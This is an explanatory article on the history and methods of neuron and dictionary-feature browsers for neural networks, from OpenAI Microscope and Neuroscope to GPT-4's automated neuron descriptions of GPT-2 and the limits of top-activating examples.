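# From single-neuron viewers to dictionary-feature browsers

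## What does a neuron or feature browser show?

A neuron or feature browser is a website with one page for each internal unit of a neural network. Each page shows the inputs, usually snippets of text or images, that the unit responds to most strongly, often with a short description and some statistics. Researchers use it to get a first idea of what the unit does without running the model themselves. Neuronpedia, an open-source platform, is a current example. Its *Introduction* lists 8.6 million neurons from ten language models, and the platform also lets users search 50 million learned units and other vectors.

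The first browsers gave a page to each neuron, a component of the network itself. From late 2023, most new browsers gave pages to dictionary features instead. A dictionary feature is a unit that a separate network, most often a sparse autoencoder, learns from the joint activity of many neurons. Researchers made the switch because many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes their pages hard to read. It is less clear whether the switch makes a model easier to understand.

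### Neurons, activations and directions

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block processes each token's vector separately through a wide hidden layer. A neuron is one dimension of that hidden layer. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) uses this definition for its browser of neurons in recent models.

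In the simplest design, a neuron multiplies each number in the incoming vector by a weight of its own, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The result is the neuron's activation. A common choice of function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, give a small example with an incoming vector of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A neuron with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 computes

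(0.34 × 0.2) + (−0.02 × 0.4) + (1.01 × 0.6) = 0.666

and ReLU leaves this unchanged. Another neuron in the same layer has weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its sum is about −3.02, so its activation is zero.

The neuron also has a list of output weights. The MLP block multiplies these by the activation, does the same for every other neuron, and adds the sum of the results to the token's vector, which later layers can use. A neuron has an input side (what makes it active) and an output side (what it changes when it is active). The example texts on a browser page show the input side.

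In image models, "neuron" usually means one channel of a layer, a filter that slides across the image and produces a map of activations instead of a single number. Feucht and Bau note that some researchers use the word only for a single position within that map.

The activation vector lists the activations of all neurons in a layer at one token. In Feucht and Bau's three-neuron layer, it is (0.67, 1.57, 0). A direction is a fixed weighted mix of neurons. With weights of 0.6, 0.8 and 0, the activation vector's value along that direction is (0.6 × 0.67) + (0.8 × 1.57), or about 1.66. A single neuron is a direction with a weight of 1 on that neuron and 0 on the others.

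Directions matter because a concept (a property of the input that a model may represent, such as "French text") need not match any one neuron. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a dictionary feature for Arabic script in a small transformer with 512 neurons. The feature's direction gave a weight of at least 0.1, positive or negative, to 27 neurons. The neuron most correlated with the feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic was a small part. Someone browsing the model neuron by neuron would probably have missed that it represented Arabic script.

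### Making a page

A browser page shows the texts that most strongly activate a neuron or dictionary feature, called its top-activating examples. It shades the tokens where the neuron or feature was active, so readers can see which word in a sentence was responsible. To find these examples, the browser's makers run a large collection of text through the model, record the activation at each token, and keep the texts with the highest values. The method is nearly the same for neurons and features because both have an activation at every token.

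For GLUScope, Gerstner and Schütze ran OLMo-7B, an open language model, on slightly more than 20 million tokens from 45,734 texts. For each list on a neuron's page, they kept sixteen texts, or about one in 2,900, and included each text only once even if several of its tokens scored high. The page cuts each text off two tokens after the token of interest, and hovering over a token shows its exact activation.

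It is less obvious what counts as a "high" activation in newer models, because many of them have gated neurons. A gated neuron computes two weighted sums of the incoming vector, *g* and *u*, and its activation is Swish(*g*) × *u*, where Swish is a smoothed version of ReLU. This activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and it can be positive either because both sums are positive or because both are negative. Gerstner and Schütze therefore keep a separate list for each combination of signs.

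One neuron in OLMo's last layer shows why it helps to separate texts by the signs of the two sums. Its output weights promote the word "again". When both sums were positive, the texts with the largest activations had no visible pattern, and the strongest activation was on the word "door". When both sums were negative, which happened about 17% of the time, the top texts were mostly places where "again" was the correct or a plausible next word, as after "once". An ordinary list of the highest activations would have left those texts out.

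Pages often show more than examples. A Neuronpedia page also lists the output tokens the unit most promotes, shows how often the unit is active, and has a box where readers can type new text and see the activations.

### Reading a page

Suppose someone runs five short texts through a model and records unit 17's highest activation in each.

| Text | Most active token | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| The recipe needs one cup of flour | cup | 8.1 |
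| Add one teaspoon of salt | teaspoon | 7.4 |
| Pour in half a litre of milk | litre | 6.9 |
| The plank is three metres long | metres | 0.3 |
| She left her cup on the table | cup | 0.1 |

A page that keeps the top three texts would show three cooking instructions, each with a measure shaded, and a reader would naturally guess that the unit detects measures in recipes. In the two texts left off the page, the low value on "metres" counts against the guess that the unit detects any unit of measurement, and the second "cup" counts against the guess that it detects the word "cup".

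A careful reader then tries new texts that could prove the guess wrong. Suppose the unit's activation is 6.6 on "litres" in "The tank holds forty litres of petrol", which has nothing to do with cooking, but only 0.2 on "pound" in "Melt a pound of butter", which is about cooking. Both results count against "measures in recipes" and fit "units of volume". The original guess was a fair reading of the page, but it went wrong because every volume in the top three examples happened to be in a recipe.

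*Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research* warns that top-activating examples can mislead, and calls testing on new text a crucial part of checking one's understanding of a feature. Neuronpedia includes live testing for this reason.

### Three claims that a page may suggest

A reader of the page for unit 17 might conclude that the unit responds to volumes, that it responds only to volumes, or that the model uses it to deal with volumes. Top-activating examples are decent evidence for the first claim but much weaker evidence for the other two.

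Even "responds to volumes" needs some care, because the examples come from texts on which the unit fired and so cannot show the volumes it missed. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured this gap for dictionary features of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They gave a language model fifteen texts on which a feature had fired, asked it for ten similar ones, and counted how often the feature fired on the new texts. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, only 82 (about 6%) fired on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. But the share may be higher among dictionary features as a whole, because Tian and colleagues had first filtered out almost four fifths of their sample, largely features that were rare or that stopped firing when they shortened the text.

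Whether a unit responds *only* to X depends on how it responds to everything outside the top of the list. A unit is monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which each neuron would fire only for one visual property, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve. If unit 17 also responded to chess notation, with activations that peaked at 6, enough recipes with higher activations would keep every chess game off its page.

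Bricken and colleagues measured how much less selective a feature can look at weaker activations. Arabic script made up 98% of the tokens on which their Arabic feature was strongly active, but only 25% of those on which it was barely active. Strong activations matter most because they have more effect on the model's output, but they also make a unit look more selective than it does across its full range of activations.

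The choice of texts can also mislead. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked up the top sentences for units of BERT, an older language model, in four collections of text. The units were coordinates of the model's final-layer vector, not neurons in an MLP block. For unit 221, the top sentences from questions on the website Quora were about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia were about historical events with dates, and those from novels were about people taking things out of pockets and bags. Any one of these lists would have looked like a clear answer. On average, the units had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. People also see patterns where there are none. Two annotators both saw a pattern in 14% of sets of ten randomly drawn sentences, compared with 80% for the top sentences of a unit. The patterns were therefore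 mostly real, but they held only within one kind of text.

Input examples can't show whether the model *uses* a unit for X, because that depends on how the unit affects the output. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) test the two separately. They first check whether a neuron activates on all and only the texts that fit its description, then change its activation to see whether the output changes accordingly. For a neuron described as detecting years, they would give the model "The year after 2023 is" but set the neuron to the activation it has on "The year after 2000 is". If the model relies on that neuron for the year, it should now answer 2001. In GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, they found no task in which changing a single neuron altered the answer in this way.

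Simpler interventions turn a unit off or up. Feucht and Bau describe an image classifier with a unit for snow; switching it off lowered accuracy on the class "ski resort" by 9 to 10%. Turning a unit up does not always have the effect its page suggests. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives the example of a dictionary feature that fired strongly on the word "primary". Forcing its activation up made the model repeat the word "school", as if finishing the phrase "primary school".

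A unit that looks dull can also turn out to matter. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes a test of one neuron labeled as the word "is" in sentences about state capitals. The researchers multiplied its activation by factors between 0 and 2 on prompts whose correct answer was a capital, such as Austin. In a majority of the prompts, this changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as Texas. A list of texts with "is" shaded would give a reader little reason to expect that effect. However, the test covers only one neuron, which the researchers picked because their method had already ranked it as the most influential in its group.

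*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) turned distinctions of this kind into separate scores for a unit's written description. Responsiveness is high when texts that strongly activate the unit reliably contain the described concept, and purity is high when unrelated texts do not strongly activate it. Faithfulness measures whether changing the unit's activation makes the model produce more text about the concept. Clarity measures whether another model can use the description to write new texts that activate the unit. One dictionary feature responded to the expression "under someone's belt" but was described as "belt". The description scored well on responsiveness and purity but badly on clarity, because a model asked to write about belts does not usually produce that expression.

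The scores can also diverge across a whole set of descriptions. Puri and colleagues took a set of neurons from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and selected the 10% whose descriptions best predicted their activations, which was the usual measure of a good description. Compared with the full set, the selected descriptions were only marginally better on clarity and responsiveness, and were worse on purity.

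## What were the first neuron catalogues built for?

The first neuron catalogues were built to let researchers look up any neuron in seconds and check what other people had claimed about it. OpenAI Microscope offered this for image models from April 2020. Neuroscope followed for language models in 2022, and in 2023 DeepDecipher combined Neuroscope's examples with other data about the same neurons.

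### OpenAI Microscope

OpenAI's *Microscope* is a collection of pictures for every significant layer and neuron of several widely studied vision models. OpenAI wanted people to be able to check claims about these neurons. Its launch post gives the example of a researcher who proposes that one neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier that won the ImageNet competition in 2014, detects cars by combining a wheel detector with a window detector. Each neuron has its own label and link (4c:447 for the supposed car detector, 4b:373 for the wheels and 4b:237 for the windows), so anyone who doubts the claim can look at the pages for all three.

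The pictures may show that the three neurons respond to cars, wheels and windows, but whether the car neuron combines the other two depends on the weights between them. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined such connections in InceptionV1, including the 5 × 5 grid of weights that links a simple curve detector to a more sophisticated one. The strong positive weights lay along the shape of a curve, so the later neuron becomes more active when the earlier one detects pieces of a curve in the right places.

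One of OpenAI's main arguments for Microscope was speed. The software for making the pictures was already public but tedious to use, and the site cut the wait from minutes to seconds. Its links also helped researchers at different institutions to be sure that they meant the same neuron, since InceptionV1 alone existed in five versions. Making pictures for whole networks can take hundreds of hours of GPU time, so OpenAI hoped that sharing them would keep the field open to people with little computing power.

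OpenAI's launch post for Microscope gave the number of models as eight in one place and nine in another. InfoQ reported eight, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches Microscope to visualize the neurons in popular machine learning models* reported nine. Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) counted 13 in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*. OpenAI had planned to add models and added at least one in 2021, which probably explains most of the difference. The launch post still linked to the site in August 2026, but that doesn't show that the site still works.

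### Drawing what a neuron responds to

The most distinctive picture on a Microscope page comes from feature visualisation, which generates an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron. "Feature" here means any property that a network detects, not a dictionary feature. Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert explained the method in *Feature Visualization* (2017).

The process starts with an image of random noise. The software runs it through the network, records the neuron's activation, and calculates how much that activation would change if each pixel changed slightly. These rates of change make up the gradient. The software then moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation:

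new image = old image + step size × gradient

It repeats this many times and never changes the network itself.

The small neuron from the previous section, with weights of 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, shows what one step does. As long as its activation is positive, its gradient is its list of weights. With a step size of 0.1, the three inputs change by 0.034, −0.002 and 0.101, and the activation rises from 0.666 to about 0.780. Most of the rise comes from the third input, which has the largest weight. In a deep network, the gradient depends on the current image, so the software must recalculate it at every step.

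Without constraints, this process fills the image with fine, meaningless patterns that activate the neuron strongly but do not occur in real photographs. Researchers therefore add constraints. They can penalise sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, although this also discourages genuine edges. They can shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step, so that a pattern helps only if it still activates the neuron after these small changes. They can also use a second network that has learned what real images look like. This gives the most realistic results, but makes it hard to tell which network produced which details.

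Microscope also showed dataset examples, the image counterpart of top-activating texts. A real photograph contains many things unrelated to the neuron's response, whereas a generated image contains only what raised the activation. But a single generated image may show only one of several things the neuron responds to, and it doesn't show what activates the neuron more weakly.

One neuron in *Feature Visualization* illustrates why researchers need both generated images and dataset examples. The first generated image had eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. The researchers then generated several images together and rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so the neuron seemed more likely to detect fur than heads. The dataset examples broadly supported this, and included a spoon whose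 colour and texture resembled dog fur.

Another view on the site, the synthetic tuning curve, plots a neuron's response to artificial test patterns. Synced's *OpenAI Puts CV Models Under Their Microscope* notes that the idea came from neuroscience. The method suits simple neurons best. Olah and colleagues drew curves with different angles, curvatures and backgrounds, and found that each curve detector fired only near its expected angle and did not respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. When they rotated a photograph that activated one detector, that detector gradually stopped firing and the detector for the next angle began to fire.

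### What researchers found in image models

OpenAI said the quick access Microscope gave helped its researchers discover high-low frequency detectors, which are neurons that respond when one side of a small region has fine detail and the other side is smooth. Olah and colleagues think the network uses them to find the edges of objects, especially against an out-of-focus background. Browsing can reveal such neurons where a targeted search cannot, because nobody had thought to look for them. The researchers were confused by these neurons at first and found them simple only in retrospect.

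In March 2021 OpenAI added a version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to its neuron catalogue. OpenAI had studied CLIP's neurons using feature visualisation and dataset examples, and it published these for every neuron in that version. One neuron responded to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. Others revealed associations that OpenAI considered harmful. Fortune (2021) reported on a "Middle East" neuron that also responded to terrorism, and on a neuron that fired for both dark-skinned people and gorillas.

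The CLIP researchers also tested whether the model used what a neuron detected. A "finance" neuron responded to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". When they forced this neuron to fire, CLIP classified a picture of a dog as a piggy bank.

OpenAI warned that going through the neurons would not give a complete account of CLIP. The model could often tell that a personal photo came from San Francisco, and sometimes recognised the neighbourhood, but OpenAI's researchers looked for a San Francisco neuron and did not find one. The city did not seem to break down into neurons for "California" and "city" either. They suspected that the information lay in a direction or in some more complicated pattern of activations, which would have no page in a catalogue of neurons. *Feature Visualization* had raised a related doubt in 2017. It described a neuron that responded to cats, foxes and cars, and suggested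 that neurons might not be the right units to study.

### Neuroscope and the move to text

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, built Neuroscope as a counterpart to Microscope for language models. *DeepDecipher* (Garde, Kran and Barez, 2023) lists 25 models in Neuroscope: four versions of GPT-2, three Pythia models, and a range of small models, some of which use SoLU, an activation function intended to make neurons easier to interpret. Each neuron's page shows the twenty text sequences that activated the neuron most. Garde and colleagues, who republished the data, give the sequence length as 1,024 tokens, but Gerstner and Schütze give it as 2,048.

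Nanda ran each model on text similar to its training data, using 9 billion tokens of OpenWebText (a collection of web pages), 2 billion tokens of the Pile (a more varied collection), or 1.4 billion tokens of web text from C4 and 0.3 billion of Python code. Matching the text to the training data should reduce the problem Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT, where a unit's apparent meaning depended on the collection. But larger collections also produce more extreme examples. If sequences are 1,024 tokens long, a list of twenty from OpenWebText contains about one in every 440,000, compared with one in 2,900 for a GLUScope list, so a neuron's weaker responses are even less likely to appear.

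Some pages were easy to read but still left the neuron's role unclear. Neuron 456 in a one-layer model was active on "the" after "love", in what looked like comments on arts-and-crafts blogs. A reader could not tell from such examples whether the neuron detects the phrase "love the" or enthusiastic comments about crafts. Nanda provided an interactive version for testing such guesses on new text. He warned that people could easily mistake a fork neuron for a cutlery neuron, or a fiction neuron for a romance-novel neuron if the fiction in the dataset happens to be mostly romance.

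The way a model splits words can mislead readers too. Suppose "Eiffel Tower" becomes four tokens, "E", "iff", "el" and "Tower", and a neuron fires on the last. If deleting "Eiffel" stops it from firing, readers may conclude that it detects the Eiffel Tower, when it might need only "E", "iff" and "Tower". Deleting the whole word can't distinguish between these cases because it removes "el" along with the other two tokens.

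Neuroscope had no equivalent of Microscope's generated images. Software can generate an image by adjusting random pixels in small steps, but it can't do the same with text because there are no intermediate steps between one word and another. The model does turn each word into a vector, and software can adjust the vector's numbers freely, but the result may not correspond to any word.

Baeumel and colleagues measured this gap in BERT. They sampled 924 units from its twelve layers, each unit being a coordinate of a layer's output rather than an MLP neuron. For each unit, they generated an input one word long by following the gradient for 5,000 steps, then compared it with the vocabulary word that activated the unit most. The generated inputs reached an average activation of 42.5, while the best words averaged 1.28, about 3% as much.

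The generated inputs also did not resemble words. Their similarity to the closest word averaged 0.12, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. For comparison, "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit". The three words closest to one generated input were "triple", "slightest" and "serie".

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that individual words do not capture what these units encode. That may be right, but part of the gap could come from their method. They used none of the constraints that make feature visualisation work for images, so their inputs may be the textual equivalent of those meaningless patterns, which never appear in a model's normal input. They also tested one word at a time, and a unit that responds to phrases would score poorly on such a test. Either way, readers could not interpret the generated inputs. Neuroscope's users had to rely on real texts, without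 a second kind of evidence to separate what causes a neuron to activate from what merely occurs alongside it.

Neuroscope also lacked a good way for people to find where to start. *Interactive Layerscope*, a small project based on Neuroscope's interactive version, shows the activations of a whole layer at once because its makers did not know which neuron to look at. Much of Neuroscope's influence came through projects that built on it. Its data helped fill the first version of Neuronpedia, and Gerstner and Schütze call it the main inspiration for GLUScope, although they note that Neuroscope has not kept up with newer models.

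### DeepDecipher

Garde and colleagues built DeepDecipher to make this kind of data easier to search and combine. It showed Neuroscope's examples next to the descriptions that OpenAI had generated with GPT-4 for neurons in two GPT-2 models. It also included diagrams from the Neuron to Graph method, which replaces tokens in texts that strongly activate a neuron to find which tokens the activation depends on. When the paper came out, the diagrams covered only one model, which had six layers.

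The diagrams made neurons searchable by word. In the six-layer model, eight neurons responded to "apple". Five were about the company, two were about the fruit, and one was ambiguous, which suggests that the model at least partly separates the two meanings. Seven neurons responded to "hello" and none to "hola", which fits with mostly English training data.

Other counts are harder to interpret. Garde and colleagues treat the number of neurons for "love" (20), "happy" (9) and "morose" (0) as a rough measure of how finely the model distinguishes emotions. But such counts may largely reflect how common a word is. Elsewhere, a search for "the" returned 1,976 neurons and one for "dream" returned four. A model may also still represent a concept when the search finds no neuron for it, as the missing San Francisco neuron in CLIP had already suggested.

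Garde and colleagues had done little user testing. They also warned that all three kinds of data rely on the examples that activate a neuron most. A neuron's examples, diagram and written description can therefore agree and still be misleading if the neuron behaves differently at lower activations.

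## What happened when GPT-4 explained every neuron in GPT-2?

In May 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short description of every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and then score each description by how well it predicted the neuron's activations. Readers of earlier catalogues had to describe the neurons themselves, which was impractical for a model with 307,200 of them. The vast majority of GPT-4's descriptions scored poorly. OpenAI reported over 1,000 neurons whose descriptions scored at least 0.8 out of 1, but a separate test that year found that even these descriptions were often wrong. A low score could mean either that the neuron had no coherent meaning or that the description had missed it.

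### From top examples to a score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, ran the same three steps on every neuron:

1. GPT-4 reads some of the neuron's top-activating examples and writes a short description of what they have in common.
2. GPT-4 receives only this description and some new text, and estimates how active the neuron would be at each token.
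3. A program compares these simulated activations with the real ones.

*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts through GPT-2 XL and showed GPT-4 the five that most activated each neuron. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) gives the figures as 50,000 excerpts and the top 20. GPT-4 saw each excerpt as a column of tokens with the activation next to each one. OpenAI found that top excerpts led to better descriptions than random ones, but they also gave GPT-4 the same narrow view that a person gets from a Neuroscope page.

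In the second step, the only information GPT-4 has about the neuron is its description. If the simulated activations are accurate, the description must contain most of the information needed to predict the neuron's real activations.

The explanation score is the correlation between the real and simulated activations. Write *a* for the real activation at a token, *s* for the simulated one, and *ā* and *s̄* for their averages. Then, adding up over all tokens,

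score = Σ(*a* − *ā*)(*s* − *s̄*) / √[Σ(*a* − *ā*)² × Σ(*s* − *s̄*)²]

The score is 1 if the simulated values rise and fall exactly in step with the real ones, and about 0 if the two are unrelated. Only the pattern matters, so a simulator that predicts 6 wherever the real value is 10 can still score 1.

The OpenAI team found a neuron that responded to "stop" in phrases such as "don't stop". Suppose we run such a neuron on the sentence "Don't stop near the bus stop", with each word as one token. The numbers in this example are invented.

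| Token | Real activation | Simulated from "the word 'stop'" | Simulated from "'stop' after 'don't'" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| stop | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| near | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bus | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| stop | 0 | 6 | 0 |

For the broader description, both averages are 2. The products of the differences from these averages add up to 36, and the squared differences add up to 80 and 48, so the score is 36 / √(80 × 48), or about 0.58. The narrower description scores about 0.98. The broader one scores lower only because the sentence contains a second "stop", and both would score 0.98 if the sentence ended in "bus lane" instead.

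EleutherAI, a research group that developed scoring methods that need less compute in 2024, used a neuron like this to argue that the explanation score is too lenient towards broad descriptions. Excessive breadth was a known weakness of GPT-4's descriptions. In their contributions statement, Bills and colleagues credit Leo Gao with finding the "don't stop" neuron and first noticing that the descriptions were overly broad.

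The paper also used a stricter score based on the model's output. Bills and colleagues replaced a neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measured how much GPT-2's predictions changed. They divided this by the change from fixing the neuron at its average activation, and subtracted the result from 1. A perfect simulation would leave the predictions unchanged and score 1, while a simulation no better than the fixed average would score 0. This score took a lot of computation, so the paper mostly relied on correlation, which Atkinson and Feucht describe as a reasonable proxy. OpenAI also checked that people preferred the descriptions with higher scores.

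### Scores across the network

GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 6,400 neurons each, and the average score in layer 10 was 0.147. The score is a correlation, so squaring it gives the share of the variation in a neuron's activations that the description accounts for. That share is about 2% for a score of 0.147 and 64% for a score of 0.8.

Lee and colleagues got a similar result when they repeated the procedure on ten random neurons from each layer. GPT-4's descriptions scored an average of 0.121, although the simulator was a cheaper model, GPT-3.5.

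Scores were lower in deeper layers, and Lee and colleagues note that the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons were mostly in early layers. Scores also dropped sharply when OpenAI applied the method to larger models. OpenAI thought this might be because later layers are harder to explain.

OpenAI also hired contractors to write descriptions, and found that GPT-4's were worse than the human ones.

The choice of scoring text greatly affected the scores. Most neurons are rarely active, so a random sample of text may contain hardly any of a neuron's activations. Bills and colleagues therefore also scored descriptions on a mixture of top-activating and random excerpts, which gave higher scores than random text alone. Huang and colleagues report that the mixture contained five excerpts of each kind. Bills and colleagues used it partly because a polysemantic neuron may have no simple description that covers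 everything it does. If one concept dominates the neuron's strongest activations, a description of that concept can score well on the mixture and still leave out the rest of the neuron's behavior.

OpenAI considered most of the neurons with high scores uninteresting. To find neurons that did more than respond to particular words, the team compared GPT-4's descriptions with a simple table of each neuron's average activation on every token. This led them to neurons for similes, among others. Pichat, Campoli and colleagues (2024), in *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI*, list more of the team's finds:

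- a neuron for "had" in hypothetical contexts
- a neuron for "together", but only after "get"
- a neuron for breaks in a pattern, such as 1, 2, 3, 5
- a neuron that was active when the next word was likely to be "from"

### The neuron viewer

OpenAI released the results on a public website, the neuron viewer, where anyone could look up a neuron's activations. Unlike Neuroscope, the viewer also gave every neuron a written description and a score indicating how far to trust it.

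Besides top-activating examples, the data behind the site included random samples from several ranges of activation and a completely random sample, according to the project's documentation as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. For each neuron, the data also listed the most strongly connected neurons in earlier and later layers. OpenAI added a list of neurons that scored well even on random text, with the note "possibly monosemantic?"

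In August 2023 OpenAI reported a bug in these data. The team had run GPT-2 with an optimised version of its activation function instead of the original, so the recorded activations were slightly off. In GPT-2 small, which OpenAI had added in July, the median error was 0.009 and one activation in a thousand was off by more than about 0.17. OpenAI said the model behaved very similarly with either version of the function.

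The method outlasted the website's original data. Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* page shows a modified version that uses newer models, such as GPT-4o, to write descriptions. Transluce, a research lab, later used the same cycle of describing, simulating and comparing for its own neuron descriptions.

### Were the high scores reliable?

A reader of the viewer could easily take a high score as confirmation that an explanation is correct. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, cites a GPT-2 neuron that GPT-4 described as responding to citations. It treats the neuron's real activations on a sentence in which Moses receives a command as confirming the description, but one matching sentence is weak evidence that the neuron responds only to citations.

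Huang and colleagues tested the best descriptions more systematically. They counted about 1,700 neurons (0.6% of the total) with scores of at least 0.8 and picked 300 of them at random. For each one, they asked GPT-3.5 for twenty words or phrases that fitted the description and put each into a sentence. They also searched a large collection of text for places where the neuron was active, and asked GPT-3.5 whether those fitted the description. When they checked the sentences by hand, over 95% were valid.

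On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the texts that fitted their descriptions (the precision), and 50% of the texts that activated them fitted the descriptions (the recall). F1, which combines the two, averaged 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons scored zero, so GPT-4's descriptions did capture something real about the neurons. But one neuron for "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" and not on "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Within this group of 300, a higher explanation score did not go with a higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1).

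Some of the gap may come from how the two evaluations weight activations. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, so a weak response to an unrelated word counted as much as a strong one. The explanation score gives large activations more weight.

The small number of excerpts is probably a more important reason. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the description "year 2000 and 2001". All five top-activating excerpts would contain "2000", so the score could drop only if "2001" appeared in one of the five random excerpts. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. The description would almost always get a perfect score despite being wrong about half of what it covers.

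In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) later found the same weakness when they tested 18 ways to score descriptions. They made the correct labels for a concept too narrow by deleting half at random, or too broad by adding extra ones. A sound score should fall in both cases. Plain correlation passed, but correlation on a mixture of top-activating and random examples failed.

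Huang and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4's descriptions could identify the neurons that affect a model's answers. They chose common concepts, such as numbers, verbs and locations, that covered about 80,000 of the descriptions. They gave GPT-2 XL tasks such as naming a country's capital or converting miles to kilometres. As in their example about years, they swapped in activations from another prompt, but this time for groups of neurons at once. Choosing neurons by their descriptions worked about as well as choosing them at random, except for neurons related to numbers.

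Choosing neurons by their activations worked much better. When Huang and colleagues selected neurons that were active on the concept but not on other words, the top 20% of the first layer accounted for 80% of the effect. This method had the advantage of using activations from the test sentences themselves. Even so, groups of neurons in that layer clearly carried the relevant information, and GPT-4's descriptions did not help find them.

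### Were the neurons to blame for the low scores?

A low score could mean that the neuron is a poor unit to study, that GPT-4 described it badly, that GPT-4 simulated its activations badly from the description, or that no short description could capture its behavior. The evidence suggests that all four contributed to the low scores.

GPT-4's descriptions certainly had room for improvement, because people wrote better ones. Scores also improved when OpenAI asked GPT-4 to think of possible counterexamples and revise its description using the neuron's activations on them.

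Lee and colleagues tried a simpler change, replacing the long columns of tokens and numbers with ordinary text followed by a list of the most active tokens. With GPT-3.5 writing the descriptions, the average score for random neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4 it rose only from 0.121 to 0.124, and the differences between GPT-4's prompts were not statistically significant overall. The awkward format therefore doesn't explain GPT-4's low scores, although seeing more varied examples might still have helped.

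OpenAI also built "neuron puzzles", invented activation patterns with a known correct description, which test description writing without the complications of a real neuron. But there were only 19, and Lee and colleagues' comparisons on them were of borderline statistical significance.

The simulator is harder to assess. OpenAI found that larger models simulated neurons better but still did not match people, so some good descriptions probably got lower scores than they deserved. Lee and colleagues' results fit this. They picked neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's viewer, had GPT-4 describe them again with the original prompt, and used GPT-3.5 as the simulator. The average score fell to 0.228. OpenAI's revisions to its published descriptions may also have contributed to the drop. Selection may have contributed too, since neurons picked for high scores tend to score lower on a second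 test because some of the first scores were high by chance.

Five of the paper's authors rated GPT-4's descriptions of neurons from this group against the viewer's pages, giving an average of 4.37 out of 5. The contrast with 0.228 suggests that a description can seem to fit a neuron's examples and still be a poor guide to its activations.

Some neurons may also do things that a short description of their input can't capture. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter or help the model count sentences, and a list of examples would look the same either way. The wording of a description can also be ambiguous. Huang and colleagues found the phrase "related to" in more than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions. They asked whether "pizza and related food items" meant Italian food in general or the ingredients of a pizza, which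 a simulator has to guess.

OpenAI warned that the neurons might be highly polysemantic, or might represent single concepts that people don't understand or have no words for. It also found that training models with different activation functions improved the explanation scores, which suggests that a network's design affects how easy its neurons are to describe.

Bills and colleagues tested the neuron as a unit of explanation most directly by searching for directions that were easier to explain than single neurons. They started with a random direction in layer 10, had GPT-4 describe it, and simulated its activations from the description. They then kept the simulated values fixed and adjusted the direction so that its real activations matched them more closely. GPT-4 described the new direction, and they repeated the cycle. The resulting directions averaged a score of 0.718, compared with 0.147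 for the layer's neurons, and scored higher than about 98.5% of those neurons.

GPT-4 could therefore write and simulate descriptions well enough to reach high scores for at least some directions, so its limitations can't fully explain why neurons scored so low. But the comparison favoured the directions, because the procedure adjusted each one to raise its score and left the neurons unchanged. It could raise a direction's score by moving it towards something easy to describe, whether or not GPT-2 used it. The procedure also used the mixture of top-activating and random text, which Oikarinen and colleagues later found unreliable.

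## Why do neurons respond to unrelated things, and why does that spoil browsing?

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents many more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron helps represent several. Training can also favour neurons with several meanings even without superposition. In both cases, a neuron's page may mix unrelated concepts or show only the strongest one. With superposition, a concept may also have no page of its own.

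In one of the best-known examples, Olah and colleagues found that neuron 4e:55 in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualisation produced cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a subtle visual property that they share. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in their small transformer that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text.

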